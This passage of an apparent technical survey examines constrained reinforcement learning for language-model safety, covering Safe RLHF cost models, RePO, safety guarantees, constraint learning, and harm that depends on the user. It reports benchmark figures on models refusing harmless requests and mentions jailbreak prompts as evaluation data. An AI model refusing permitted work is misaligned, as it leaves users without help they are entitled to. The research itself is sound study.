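The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness comparisons train a cost model $C$, which should give the more harmful answer the higher score. Comparisons alone would leave the zero point of $C$ undetermined, as they do for any reward model. Dai and colleagues use the safety labels to fix it. With $s = +1$ for a harmful answer and $s = -1$ for a harmless one, training minimises:

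$$-\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(x,y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful of the two answers. The last two terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Annotators were asked directly whether each answer was acceptable, so the cost model can estimate this, which it could not do from ordinary preference data.

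### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every response that the model might give. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they limited the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le b$$

They set $b$ to 0 in the first of three rounds of training and to −3 in the other two. During training, the program keeps a moving average of the cost and updates the multiplier with a step size $\alpha$:

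$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, (J_C - b)$$

In the first round, $\alpha$ was 0.01 and $\lambda$ started at 1, so an average cost of 5 would raise $\lambda$ by about 5% in one update.

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. From the second round, they added prompts they had used to provoke harmful answers from the previous version. Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, and people also found the final model more helpful. The researchers then tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier did.

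This is good evidence for adjusting the weight on the cost during training. It does not test the CMDP as a model of conversation, because every conversation had a single response and the whole cost arrived at its last token, so the results did not depend on how costs add up over turns. Dai and colleagues name multi-turn conversations as future work.

A limit on average cost can also allow unsafe responses. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example with two prompts in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. The response to one prompt has a cost of −10, and the response to the other has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, but the second response is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation".

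A limit on average cost can allow many harmful responses because the cost model's scores can be negative. If a harmful response cost 1 and a harmless one 0, an average limit of 0.01 would allow at most one harmful response in a hundred. If a harmful response cost 5 and a harmless one −10, up to two-thirds of responses could be harmful under a limit of zero, and up to 47% under a limit of −3.

To see the effect in training, Peng and colleagues chose sets of prompts for which Alpaca-7B's average cost started above, near or below the limit. When it started below the limit, nearly half the responses were unsafe, yet further training with Safe RLHF did not make the model safer. They report that about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training. They chose these prompts to expose the problem, so the figure does not describe typical use. On an ordinary test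 set, the cost model classified 9.4% of the responses from a released Safe RLHF model as unsafe.

Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces every negative cost with zero before taking the average:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{C(x,y),\, 0\}\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In the two-prompt example, the average is now 2.5 instead of −2.5, so the penalty applies. The program trains the model for helpfulness on every response and for lower cost only on unsafe ones. The table compares the methods on two starting models. GPT-4o judged answers to a separate set of prompts, most of which involved malicious, hateful, controversial or physically dangerous requests.

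| Starting model | Training | Change in average reward | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Instruction training only | – | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | RePO | +0.16 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

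The cost model in the fourth column also supplied the costs during training, so GPT-4o's verdicts are the more independent check, and they favour RePO as well.

RePO still does not make every response safe. A language model gives every possible text, including harmful text, a nonzero probability, so it cannot satisfy a limit on all responses. The multiplier in RePO never falls, and it would keep growing if Peng and colleagues had not capped it, at 15 for Alpaca-7B. Once it reaches the cap, training again trades harm against helpfulness at a fixed rate. RePO improves on Safe RLHF because a very safe response to one user no longer offsets an unsafe response to another.

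### What the guarantees cover

Neither Safe RLHF nor RePO guarantees anything about the finished model. Several methods from 2025 do, but their guarantees concern different quantities.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, hold back some prompts for a final test. The trained model answers $m$ of them, and the program computes an upper bound on the average cost from the sample mean $\bar{C}$ and the standard deviation $S$:

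$$U = \bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\, \frac{S}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and grows as $\delta$, the accepted risk of error, gets smaller. The program returns the model if $U$ is within the limit and "No Solution Found" otherwise. The probability that it returns a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$. The proof assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test.

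In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, the method never returned a model over the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of 30 straight successes would be about 4%.

But this guarantee covers only the average cost. If half of a model's responses have a cost of −10 and the other half have a cost of 5, the mean over 4,000 test prompts would be about −2.5, with a standard deviation of about 7.5. Even with $\delta = 0.001$, the upper bound on the mean would be about −2.1, so the model would pass even though half its responses, those with a cost of 5, are unsafe.

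The limit of zero is also less meaningful here than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons and left out the terms that use safety labels. Without those terms, the training objective does not tie a score of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe. The program can therefore establish with high confidence that a model meets a limit, but the meaning of that limit is unclear.

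Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed one:

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\{J_C(\pi) - b,\, 0\}$$

RePO removes negative costs before averaging, whereas this objective averages first. A policy that is within budget on average therefore incurs no penalty, and Pandit and colleagues state that their objective does not enforce safety for each response. They prove that an optimal policy exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. Their argument is that a larger violation would incur a penalty greater than any possible gain in reward. This holds if rewards are between 0 and $R_{\max}$, but the theorem also allows rewards as low as $-R_{\max}$, in which case the possible gain doubles and $\lambda$ has to double too.

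With rewards of up to 10 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\lambda$ would have to be 1,000. Pandit and colleagues instead choose a moderate value by experiment, and no one can be sure that training has found an optimal policy, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the model they trained.

Their criticism of the cost model in Safe RLHF may matter more. They found that it reacted to alarming words, for example by classifying as unsafe a reply that told a novelist's character to call a locksmith. Their own cost model, a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled prompt-response pairs, accepted as safe 786 of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, and human experts confirmed 714 of those. The Safe RLHF cost model accepted only 94, of which the experts confirmed 86. Dai and colleagues had measured about 86% accuracy for their combined cost model on their own test data, so the choice of prompts evidently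 makes a large difference.

Pandit and colleagues suggest that comparisons are part of the problem. If two harmless answers differ slightly, training has to give one a higher cost. Five answers to a question produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a harmless answer's cost above zero.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, set a limit on each response. They leave the language model unchanged and add the remaining budget $z$ to the state, much as an engineer might add the radiator's temperature in the thermostat example. The budget starts at $z_0 = b$, and every token uses some of it:

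$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t, a_t)}{\gamma}$$

The agent receives an infinite penalty if the budget runs out. Any nonzero probability of running out makes the expected penalty infinite, so if the best policy has a finite expected penalty, it stays within budget with probability 1.

This is the strongest of the guarantees, but it applies to the best policy, which the program can only approximate. The program searches among continuations that the language model proposes and uses a learned estimate to choose between them. In tests, 91.04% of responses stayed within budget with Alpaca-7B, and 100% with a model that already had safety training. Like the others, this guarantee depends on a learned cost model, so a harmful response that the cost model scores low counts as safe.

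### Learning constraints from demonstrations

The methods above need people to label or compare harmful responses. Constraint learning instead infers the limits from examples of how people behave. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, use the example of drivers at an intersection. Some want to turn left and others right, and some like to drive faster. Their rewards differ and have not been recorded, but they all keep their distance and avoid crashes. The aim is to learn these shared limits and apply them to a car with a new goal, such as going straight.

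The method describes each state and action by $d$ numerical features $\mathbf{f}(s,a)$, and each policy by its expected total of each feature:

$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

If the unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features, $c(s,a) = \phi^\top \mathbf{f}(s,a)$, then a policy's expected cost is $\phi^\top \mathbf{f}(\pi)$. Suppose the two features measure speeding and driving too close to the car ahead. One safe driver has totals of 2 and 6, and another has totals of 6 and 2. A policy with totals of 4 and 4 is halfway between them, so its cost is the average of theirs. Whatever the weights and budget, the new policy is within budget if both drivers are.

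In general, any policy whose features are a weighted average of the demonstrators' features is safe:

$$\mathcal{S} = \Big\{\pi : \mathbf{f}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, \mathbf{f}(\pi_i),\; w_i \ge 0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i = 1\Big\}$$

This region is the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest region that contains all of them and the straight line between any two of its points. Its flat faces are linear constraints, so an ordinary CMDP algorithm can search inside it for the best policy under a new reward. The region can exclude policies that may be safe. For example, a policy with totals of 2 and 2 lies outside it because nothing in the two demonstrations shows that less of both features is safer. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger region is certain to be safe without further assumptions.

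The example with the two answers also shows why inferring a reward from the demonstrations would not be enough. The demonstrator gives the detailed answer a quarter of the time. Any ordinary reward that makes this mixture optimal must value the two answers equally. Under such a reward, always giving the detailed answer is also optimal, even though its cost of 4 exceeds the budget of 1.

In a driving simulator, the method learned from cars that turned left or right and then produced safe policies for going straight. It needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. Sometimes the optimiser found no policy inside the safe region, so the car stood still before the intersection, which was safe but earned no reward.

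### Testing the assumptions on dialogue

The safety proof assumes that demonstrators share the same constraints, the features capture what matters, the demonstrations are safe, and costs add up over time. All four assumptions are reasonable at an intersection, but each is harder to justify in conversation.

Assistants in different products need different constraints. A pharmacist's reference tool can discuss lethal doses in detail, while a homework helper for children should not. If the demonstrations come from both, detailed discussion of lethal doses falls inside the learned region, so the method would also allow it in the homework helper. A designer could add the product to the features, but would then need enough demonstrations from each product. Acceptable answers also differ between users of the same product.

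The features have to represent dangerous combinations. Suppose one feature records whether a response encourages a two-day fast, and another records whether it tells the user to keep taking their usual dose of insulin. One safe demonstrator always encourages the fast and never recommends the usual dose. Another, who advises people who are eating normally, does the reverse. Their average features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A policy that does both in half its responses and neither in the other half averages (0.5, 0.5). This is halfway between the two demonstrators, so the method classifies the policy as safe, even though half its responses tell people to fast while taking their usual dose of insulin.

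Adding a feature for the combination would solve this case if the designer knew in advance that the combination mattered. Lindner and colleagues note that a finite problem lets the designer avoid choosing features by using a separate one for every state and action. For an assistant, this would mean one for every pair of transcript and response. The safe region would then contain only mixtures of what the demonstrators had already written. The assumption would be true by definition, and the method could not generalise to a new conversation.

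Verifying that demonstrations are safe is also hard. Anyone with a recording can check whether a driver crashed or broke the speed limit. But a transcript of reassuring advice about fasting doesn't show whether the advice was safe, because the user may not have mentioned taking insulin. If even one unsafe demonstration is mistaken for a safe one, the guarantee fails, because the region then includes the unsafe policy and everything between it and the others.

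### Harmless turns in a harmful conversation

The assumption that costs add up fails even if every label is correct. Suppose an assistant explains how to get through a two-day fast and, later in the conversation, advises the user to keep taking their usual dose of insulin. A healthy adult can safely follow the first answer, and a person who is eating normally can safely follow the second, but someone who follows both is in danger.

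Let $f$ be the cost of the fasting answer, $g$ the cost of the insulin answer, and 1 the budget for a conversation. Suitable costs would have to meet these conditions:

| Answers in the conversation | Harmful? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fasting twice | No | $2f \le 1$ |
| Insulin dose twice | No | $2g \le 1$ |
| Fasting, then insulin dose | Yes | $f + g > 1$ |

The first two conditions imply that neither $f$ nor $g$ is above 0.5, so their sum cannot exceed 1. No choice of costs works, and discounting the second answer does not help. A budget low enough to rule out the dangerous conversation also rules out at least one of the two harmless ones, because $f + g$ is never more than the larger of $2f$ and $2g$.

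The best defence of the CMDP is that its cost can depend on the state, which is the transcript. Let $H(h)$ be the harm done by a conversation with transcript $h$, and define the cost of each response as the increase in $H$ since the previous response. Without discounting, these costs add up to the harm of the whole conversation. The fasting answer has zero cost, and the insulin answer has the entire cost because the fasting answer is already in the transcript. This construction works for any $H$, so additivity is true by definition when the cost depends on the full transcript, although it is false when the cost depends only on the latest response.

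If the assistant notices its mistake and warns the user in time, $H$ falls, so this construction gives the warning a negative cost. But the method of Ji and colleagues requires nonnegative costs, because it treats an exhausted budget as a permanent failure. Under such a rule, an assistant would gain nothing from correcting itself.

Someone also has to provide the values of $H$. Annotators who label single questions and answers, as in Safe RLHF, could correctly mark both of these answers safe. To catch the danger, they would need to read whole conversations, and dangerous combinations may be rare. Even with those labels, the cost model would miss a user who asks the two questions in separate chats.

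Longer conversations also complicate the high-confidence test of Chittepu and colleagues. The test assumes that prompts come from a fixed distribution, but a user's second message depends on the assistant's first response, so training the assistant changes the messages it receives. A valid test would have to sample complete conversations with the finished model, using real people or a simulator that behaves like them.

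### From driving to language

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) defines a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) for dialogue. The state contains the dialogue history, the prompt and any text the system has looked up, and the action is the next token. The CMDP has several cost functions, such as one for toxicity, each with its own limit. The method learns the reward and the costs together from good and bad examples, so it does not assume that every demonstration is safe.

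In one good example, the assistant names Paris as the capital of France. In the matching bad example, it names Berlin and insults the user. We can't tell from this pair alone whether the error or the insult is the violation. More varied examples could separate the two, but they would still leave unclear whether a wrong answer has a low reward or a high cost, an ambiguity similar to the one about token rewards. The difference matters because a good answer elsewhere can make up for a low reward but should not make up for a broken constraint.

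Chua and colleagues also use conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. This limits safety compensation. In the example with costs of −10 and 5, the worst half of the responses has an average cost of 5, which is over the limit.

They did not test the method on dialogue, however. Their agent navigates an environment described in text, where the danger zones change. After a change, it committed fewer violations when it followed a safe path, and none when they used the learned constraints to fine-tune a small language model. An agent can avoid violations by doing very little, like the car that stood still before the intersection, so the count is informative only alongside the success rate. The test also leaves out the main difficulty of conversation, which is judging whether a violation has occurred, because anyone can check whether an agent has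 entered a danger zone.

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, move the geometry inside the language model. As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues take the activations at the last token and pass them through a small network to obtain features $\tilde{\mathbf{f}}$. They then learn a polytope, a region with flat faces, which contains the texts that satisfy every one of $K$ conditions:

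$$\phi_k^\top \tilde{\mathbf{f}} \le \xi_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K$$

With two features and limits of 0.6 and 0.7, a text at (0.2, 0.9) exceeds the second limit and counts as unsafe. Training pushes safe texts within all the limits and each unsafe text outside at least one. Before the model writes each token, a program checks the activations and, if they exceed any limit, looks for the smallest change that brings them back within all of them.

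The table gives the percentage of test examples classified correctly, with two ordinary neural networks for comparison.

| Classifier | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope | 91.2 | 90.8 | 84.0 |
| Ordinary network with as many parameters | 97.3 | 92.9 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary network with five more layers | 91.1 | 90.7 | 86.1 |

The polytope is therefore not the most accurate option, but it has two advantages. Different faces came to detect different kinds of harm, even though the labels recorded only "safe" or "unsafe". It also gives a program a definite region to steer towards. In tests with hostile prompts, steering reduced the success rate of attacks more than most other defences did, without lowering the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge.

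Chen and colleagues derive their method from the CMDP, but the polytope they learn is closer to a text classifier than to a sequential constraint. A CMDP limits a policy's expected total cost, while the polytope places each text on one side of a boundary without summing costs over steps or counting earlier responses against a budget. The proof by Lindner and colleagues does not apply to the polytope, because it concerns averages over the behaviour of safe policies, and a point halfway between the activations of two safe texts need not correspond to a safe text. The method of Lindner and colleagues also stays inside the region that the safe examples cover, whereas a fitted boundary can both accept unsafe texts and reject safe ones.

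Chen and colleagues offer a reading that would make the constraint sequential, in which the label on a text records whether the expected future cost from that point is within budget. The classifier would then estimate a value function for cost, and steering would respond to where the conversation is heading. Labels based on whether an attack succeeded come close to this because they depend on what the model went on to write, unlike labels from annotators who judge only the finished text.

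A classifier that reads the whole transcript has an advantage over a sum of separate costs when harm builds up over several turns. It can learn that advice to fast and advice to take a full dose of insulin are dangerous together, and it can intervene while the model is writing the second answer. To learn this, it would need correctly labeled training conversations that contain that combination or one much like it.

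## Harm that depends on who reads the answer

Giving each response a single cost works when the harm depends little on who reads it. Advice to clean a bathroom with a mixture of bleach and ammonia is dangerous to almost anyone who follows it, because the mixture gives off toxic gas, so an annotator can mark it unsafe without knowing who asked. But reassurance about a two-day fast is harmful only when a particular kind of person acts on it.

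*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines a response as unsafe for a specific user if it is safe for the general population but creates a risk with a particular group. The risk may be to other people. In one example, a question about how to start a fire quickly could come from a camper or from someone with a record of arson. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition that covers only harm to the user who acts on the advice.

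| Response | Who could be hurt | Does it matter who reads it? | Would asking the user help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to mix bleach and ammonia | Almost anyone who follows it | Hardly | No |
| Reassurance about a two-day fast | The reader | Yes | Usually |
| How to start a fire quickly | Other people | Yes | Rarely, because an arsonist would lie |
| A stranger's home address | The stranger | Partly, because most readers would do nothing with it | Rarely, because a stalker would lie |

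Asking the user a question helps most when the user is the person at risk. A user on insulin, for example, has a good reason to answer truthfully about medication. When other people are at risk, a developer may do better to choose one response for everyone. Refusing everyone is easier to justify if a few users could do great damage with the answer and the rest would lose little by not getting it.

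### One cost for all readers

Suppose the reassuring answer about fasting has a cost of 40 for the 5% of readers who take insulin and 0 for everyone else. Write $z$ for the user type. A cost function that receives only the question $x$ and the answer $y$ can at best return the average:

$$\bar{c}(x,y) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, c(x,y,z) = 0.05 \times 40 + 0.95 \times 0 = 2$$

Both groups send the same question and would receive the same text, so no budget for each response can allow the answer for the 95% it would help and ban it for the 5% it endangers. A budget of 1 bans it for everyone, and a budget of 3 allows it for everyone. A limit on average cost, as in Safe RLHF, does not separate the groups either, since an average budget of 1 could let half of each group receive the answer.

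The assumption that a text is equally harmful to every reader is therefore false. If the state is the transcript, the average harm across readers is still well defined, but chat data again lack the numbers needed to calculate it.

### Judging an answer with the user in view

Kempermann and colleagues tested how much an answer's safety rating changes when the judge has a profile of the user. They used language models to turn Reddit posts into questions anyone might ask about health and personal finance, and selected 48. Professionals in both fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, covering 14 facts such as income, debt, health and family. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without access to the profiles. OpenAI's o3 model then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user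 and once for the person in a profile.

Without a user profile, the average safety rating was about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable users it fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", across all three models and both fields. For users with low vulnerability it rose slightly, to between 5.1 and 5.8. The generic rating therefore overstated safety for highly vulnerable users and slightly understated it for those with low vulnerability.

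In one case, a 17-year-old user recovering from anorexia asked how to lose weight without a gym. The answer explained how to cut calories and how often to weigh oneself. The advice that people with a history of disordered eating see a professional came only at the end.

A second experiment added one, three or five facts about the user to the question. With five facts, the average rating for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating from a judge who didn't see the profile. Professionals ranked the facts by relevance to safety, and 100 regular users of language models per topic ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The choice of ranking made no significant difference, because the top five facts were nearly the same in both.

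These numbers depend heavily on the judge. Its instructions let it rate an answer one point lower than the scoring rules implied if the user was highly vulnerable, and one point higher if the user had strong resources. Up to half of the two-point fall may come from this allowance. The gap that remained after disclosure is no larger than the allowance, so the second experiment is weak evidence that disclosure leaves people at risk. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the ratings against human experts' ratings, and they recommend doing so before drawing conclusions about specific models.

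U-SafeBench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, avoids the problem of disclosure by giving the model the user's profile. It has 157 profiles, which describe medical conditions or criminal records, and 1,936 profile-instruction pairs. The model should refuse in 1,507 of these pairs. In the other 429, the user is someone like a healthy adult with no criminal record, and the model should comply.

On average, 18 models refused 18.6% of the instructions they should have refused and complied with 81.6% of the harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest safety score, 63.8%, but complied with only 69.5% of the harmless instructions. The average safety score was 42.7% for illegal or unethical activities and 10.3% for physical health. In and colleagues then had each model list what it should avoid for the user before answering. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety score to 83.5% without making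 it less helpful, but the average across 15 models rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%.

The tested models date from 2024 or earlier. The benchmark counts only a refusal as safe, so an assistant that told an insulin user to plan the fast with a doctor could fail. Many of the instructions are requests to buy something unsuitable for the user, such as alcohol when the user is pregnant, but the user might be buying it for a guest.

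Newer models also tend to answer without asking. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5, on 5,181 scenarios, each with an image, a question and a user profile hidden from the model. The models answered directly in 86% to 99% of cases, and none scored above 2.6 out of 5 for safety. Their scores rose substantially when they received the profile. Part of the score measures how well the advice fits the user, which is hard to do without the profile. The researchers also chose profiles that made ordinary advice risky, so the scores do not describe typical users.

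Other benchmarks focus on particular groups or products. *GrandGuard* (2026) lists 50 types of risk for older users, and *SafeCRS* (2026) adapts recommendations to facts about the user, such as a history of trauma, which can make a horror film a bad suggestion. *HelpBench* (2026) reports a less alarming overall figure, with one in ten responses about privacy, safety and security containing potentially problematic or harmful advice, often because the model had not considered the context.

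### What a reward model learns when raters differ

If raters favour the direct answer because they imagine a healthy reader, recruiting raters who match the people who ask may not be enough to solve the problem. A theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows why.

They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive. It may be the rater's health, income or mood, or the instructions the rater followed. They prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century mathematician. Apart from a rescaling, a response's Borda count is the sum of its chances of winning against each alternative:

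$$B(a) = \sum_{b \ne a} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of all raters, whatever their hidden context, who prefer $a$ to $b$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, the derivative of the training objective with respect to each score is zero, which means:

$$\sum_{b \ne a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = B(a)$$

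The left side increases with $r(a)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any score to any response.

Now suppose the raters perfectly represent the people who ask about fasting, and each ranks the three responses by their value to that rater. Healthy raters rank the direct answer first, asking second and refusing third. Raters on insulin rank asking first, refusing second and the direct answer third.

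| Response | Wins against answering | Wins against asking | Wins against refusing | Borda count | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | – | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 | −1.05 |
| Ask about medication | 0.05 | – | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Refuse | 0.05 | 0.00 | – | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The direct answer gets the highest reward although it has the lowest expected value. With the score for refusing set to 0, the fitted scores are about 5.3 for answering directly and 3.1 for asking. With $\beta = 1$, RLHF would multiply the odds of answering directly rather than asking by more than nine.

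The Borda count doesn't measure the size of a harm, because raters on insulin would rank the direct answer last whether it did them 40 or 4,000 units of harm. Asking has a higher expected value than answering directly if more than about 0.24% of users take insulin, but it has a higher Borda count only if more than a third of raters do.

Collecting more comparisons would not help. If the direct answer were worth −0.5 to insulin users instead of −40, every rater would make the same choices, but the direct answer would have the highest expected value, at 0.925 compared with 0.9 for asking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of expected values from such comparisons. They give the example of an assistant for college applicants that learns to say less about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, because most of the customers who rate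 it have high incomes.

The Borda count agrees with expected value when the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, as a rater's passing mood might. Taking insulin does not add noise of this kind, because it lowers the value of one response by 41 points and leaves the other two unchanged.

If every group prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher Borda count, which is why asking still ranks above refusing in the example. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses this property to study what a reward model retains from a mixed crowd. A reward model can therefore learn from such a crowd that the bleach mixture is dangerous, but it may miss a danger that affects only a few of its members. However, Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse even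 a preference that every rater shares.

The result also depends on which responses the developer includes. Suppose the comparisons contain 19 differently worded refusals instead of one. The direct answer now scores $0.95 \times 20 = 19.00$ and asking scores $0.05 + 19 = 19.05$, so asking wins, although nobody's needs or opinions have changed. Language models produce many near-duplicates, and Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. In this example, the correction would put the direct answer back in first place.

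One argument for the Borda count is that it stops a small group with extreme preferences from deciding for everyone, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out the opposite risk, that averaging can smooth away rare but important preferences. We cannot tell from the rankings alone whether a minority is in danger or just has strong preferences.

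Changing the voting rule does not solve the fasting problem. The direct answer wins 95% of its comparisons with each alternative, so the game-based method that looks for a Nash equilibrium would choose it too. If people choose more consistently when more is at stake, their choices may contain some information about how strongly they prefer an answer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that this information is limited when each person makes one comparison. If people choose the best possible answer over the worst 99.3% of the time, then for some populations no method can achieve more than about 40% of the best possible average utility. The game-based method comes close to this limit, while RLHF can do much worse, especially when training must keep the model close to its starting point.

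If each rater makes only one comparison, a 5% minority could reflect a distinct group or ordinary carelessness. A second comparison can help distinguish the two, because members of a distinct group would reject the direct answer both times. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of rater types. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines the apparent disagreement that can arise when raters have to choose between answers they consider equal.

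### Putting the user type in the state

If the state includes the user type, the answer about fasting has a cost of 0 in one state and 40 in another, so an ordinary CMDP can treat the two users differently. *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo et al., 2025) builds a safety filter on this principle. Its risk function $R(y \mid U, C)$ depends on the response $y$, the user's profile $U$ and the interaction history $C$. A language model extracts the profile from past chats, gives its confidence in each fact and marks what it cannot infer as unknown. The filter then sets rules for that user, so it could allow a suggestion to take a common painkiller when the user is a healthy adult but block it when the user is on blood thinners.

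The test set contains about 2,900 cases, and four experts rated the decision as high quality in 172 of 200 sampled cases. But GPT-4o wrote each chat history to reflect the user's profile, so the filter had evidence that it would not have for a real user who had never mentioned insulin.

A fairly accurate profile may also be less useful than it seems. Suppose a system infers whether users take insulin, and is right for 90% of those who do and 90% of those who don't. Of 1,000 people who ask about fasting, it flags 45 of the 50 on insulin and 95 of the 950 who are healthy. It clears the other 860, five of whom take insulin. For those it clears, a direct answer is worth $1 - 41 \times 5/860 = 0.76$ on average. Asking is worth 0.9 if people tell the truth, so the assistant should ask even when the profile indicates a healthy user.

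Profiles also reduce privacy. To protect 50 people, this system has to infer something about the health of all 1,000 and store the result for reuse. Some users will respond by giving false information. Hiding a medical condition to get a quick answer mainly puts the user at risk, but inventing a profession to get restricted information may endanger others. The profile can also describe the wrong person, as when a healthy user asks about fasting for a parent who takes insulin.

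Even true and harmless information about a user can make an assistant misjudge a request. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, sent harmful requests to assistants with and without memories of a user's everyday life. Averaged over eight kinds of request, the share of harmful answers was 15.8% to 243.7% higher with memories, depending on the model and the memory system. For GPT-4o, it rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%. The increase was greatest when the memories had a similar theme to the request, which suggests that they made the request look legitimate. Adding a step that checked for this mistake reduced the harm. A profile can therefore help an assistant estimate who would be hurt and still mislead it about what the user intends.

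### Learning a range of scores

A developer who does not want to identify users can still record that they differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. One version gives each response a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and predicts choices with the normal distribution function $\Phi$:

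$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

Another method divides the possible scores into evenly spaced values and learns a probability for each. A wide range of likely scores indicates that something outside the text affects people's judgments. The developer can then choose the response with the highest low-end score instead of the highest average.

In the fasting example, suppose the model learns each response's range of values correctly. At the 1st percentile, the direct answer is worth −40, refusing is worth 0 and asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant asks. This works only if the percentile is lower than the share of users at risk. If only 0.5% of users took insulin, the 1st-percentile value would not reflect the harm to them, and the assistant would answer directly even though asking would still have the higher expected value (0.9 against 0.795).

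Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward model's training data did not include which instruction each rater had followed. They then gave each reward model pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful response higher.

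| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Correct about helpfulness on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, without caution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious choice, since learning a range without using its low end made the result worse. The method also detected the mixture of two kinds of data. In the version with means and standard deviations, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The hidden fact in this test was the instruction to the rater, so the results do not show how well the method finds a small group of at-risk readers.

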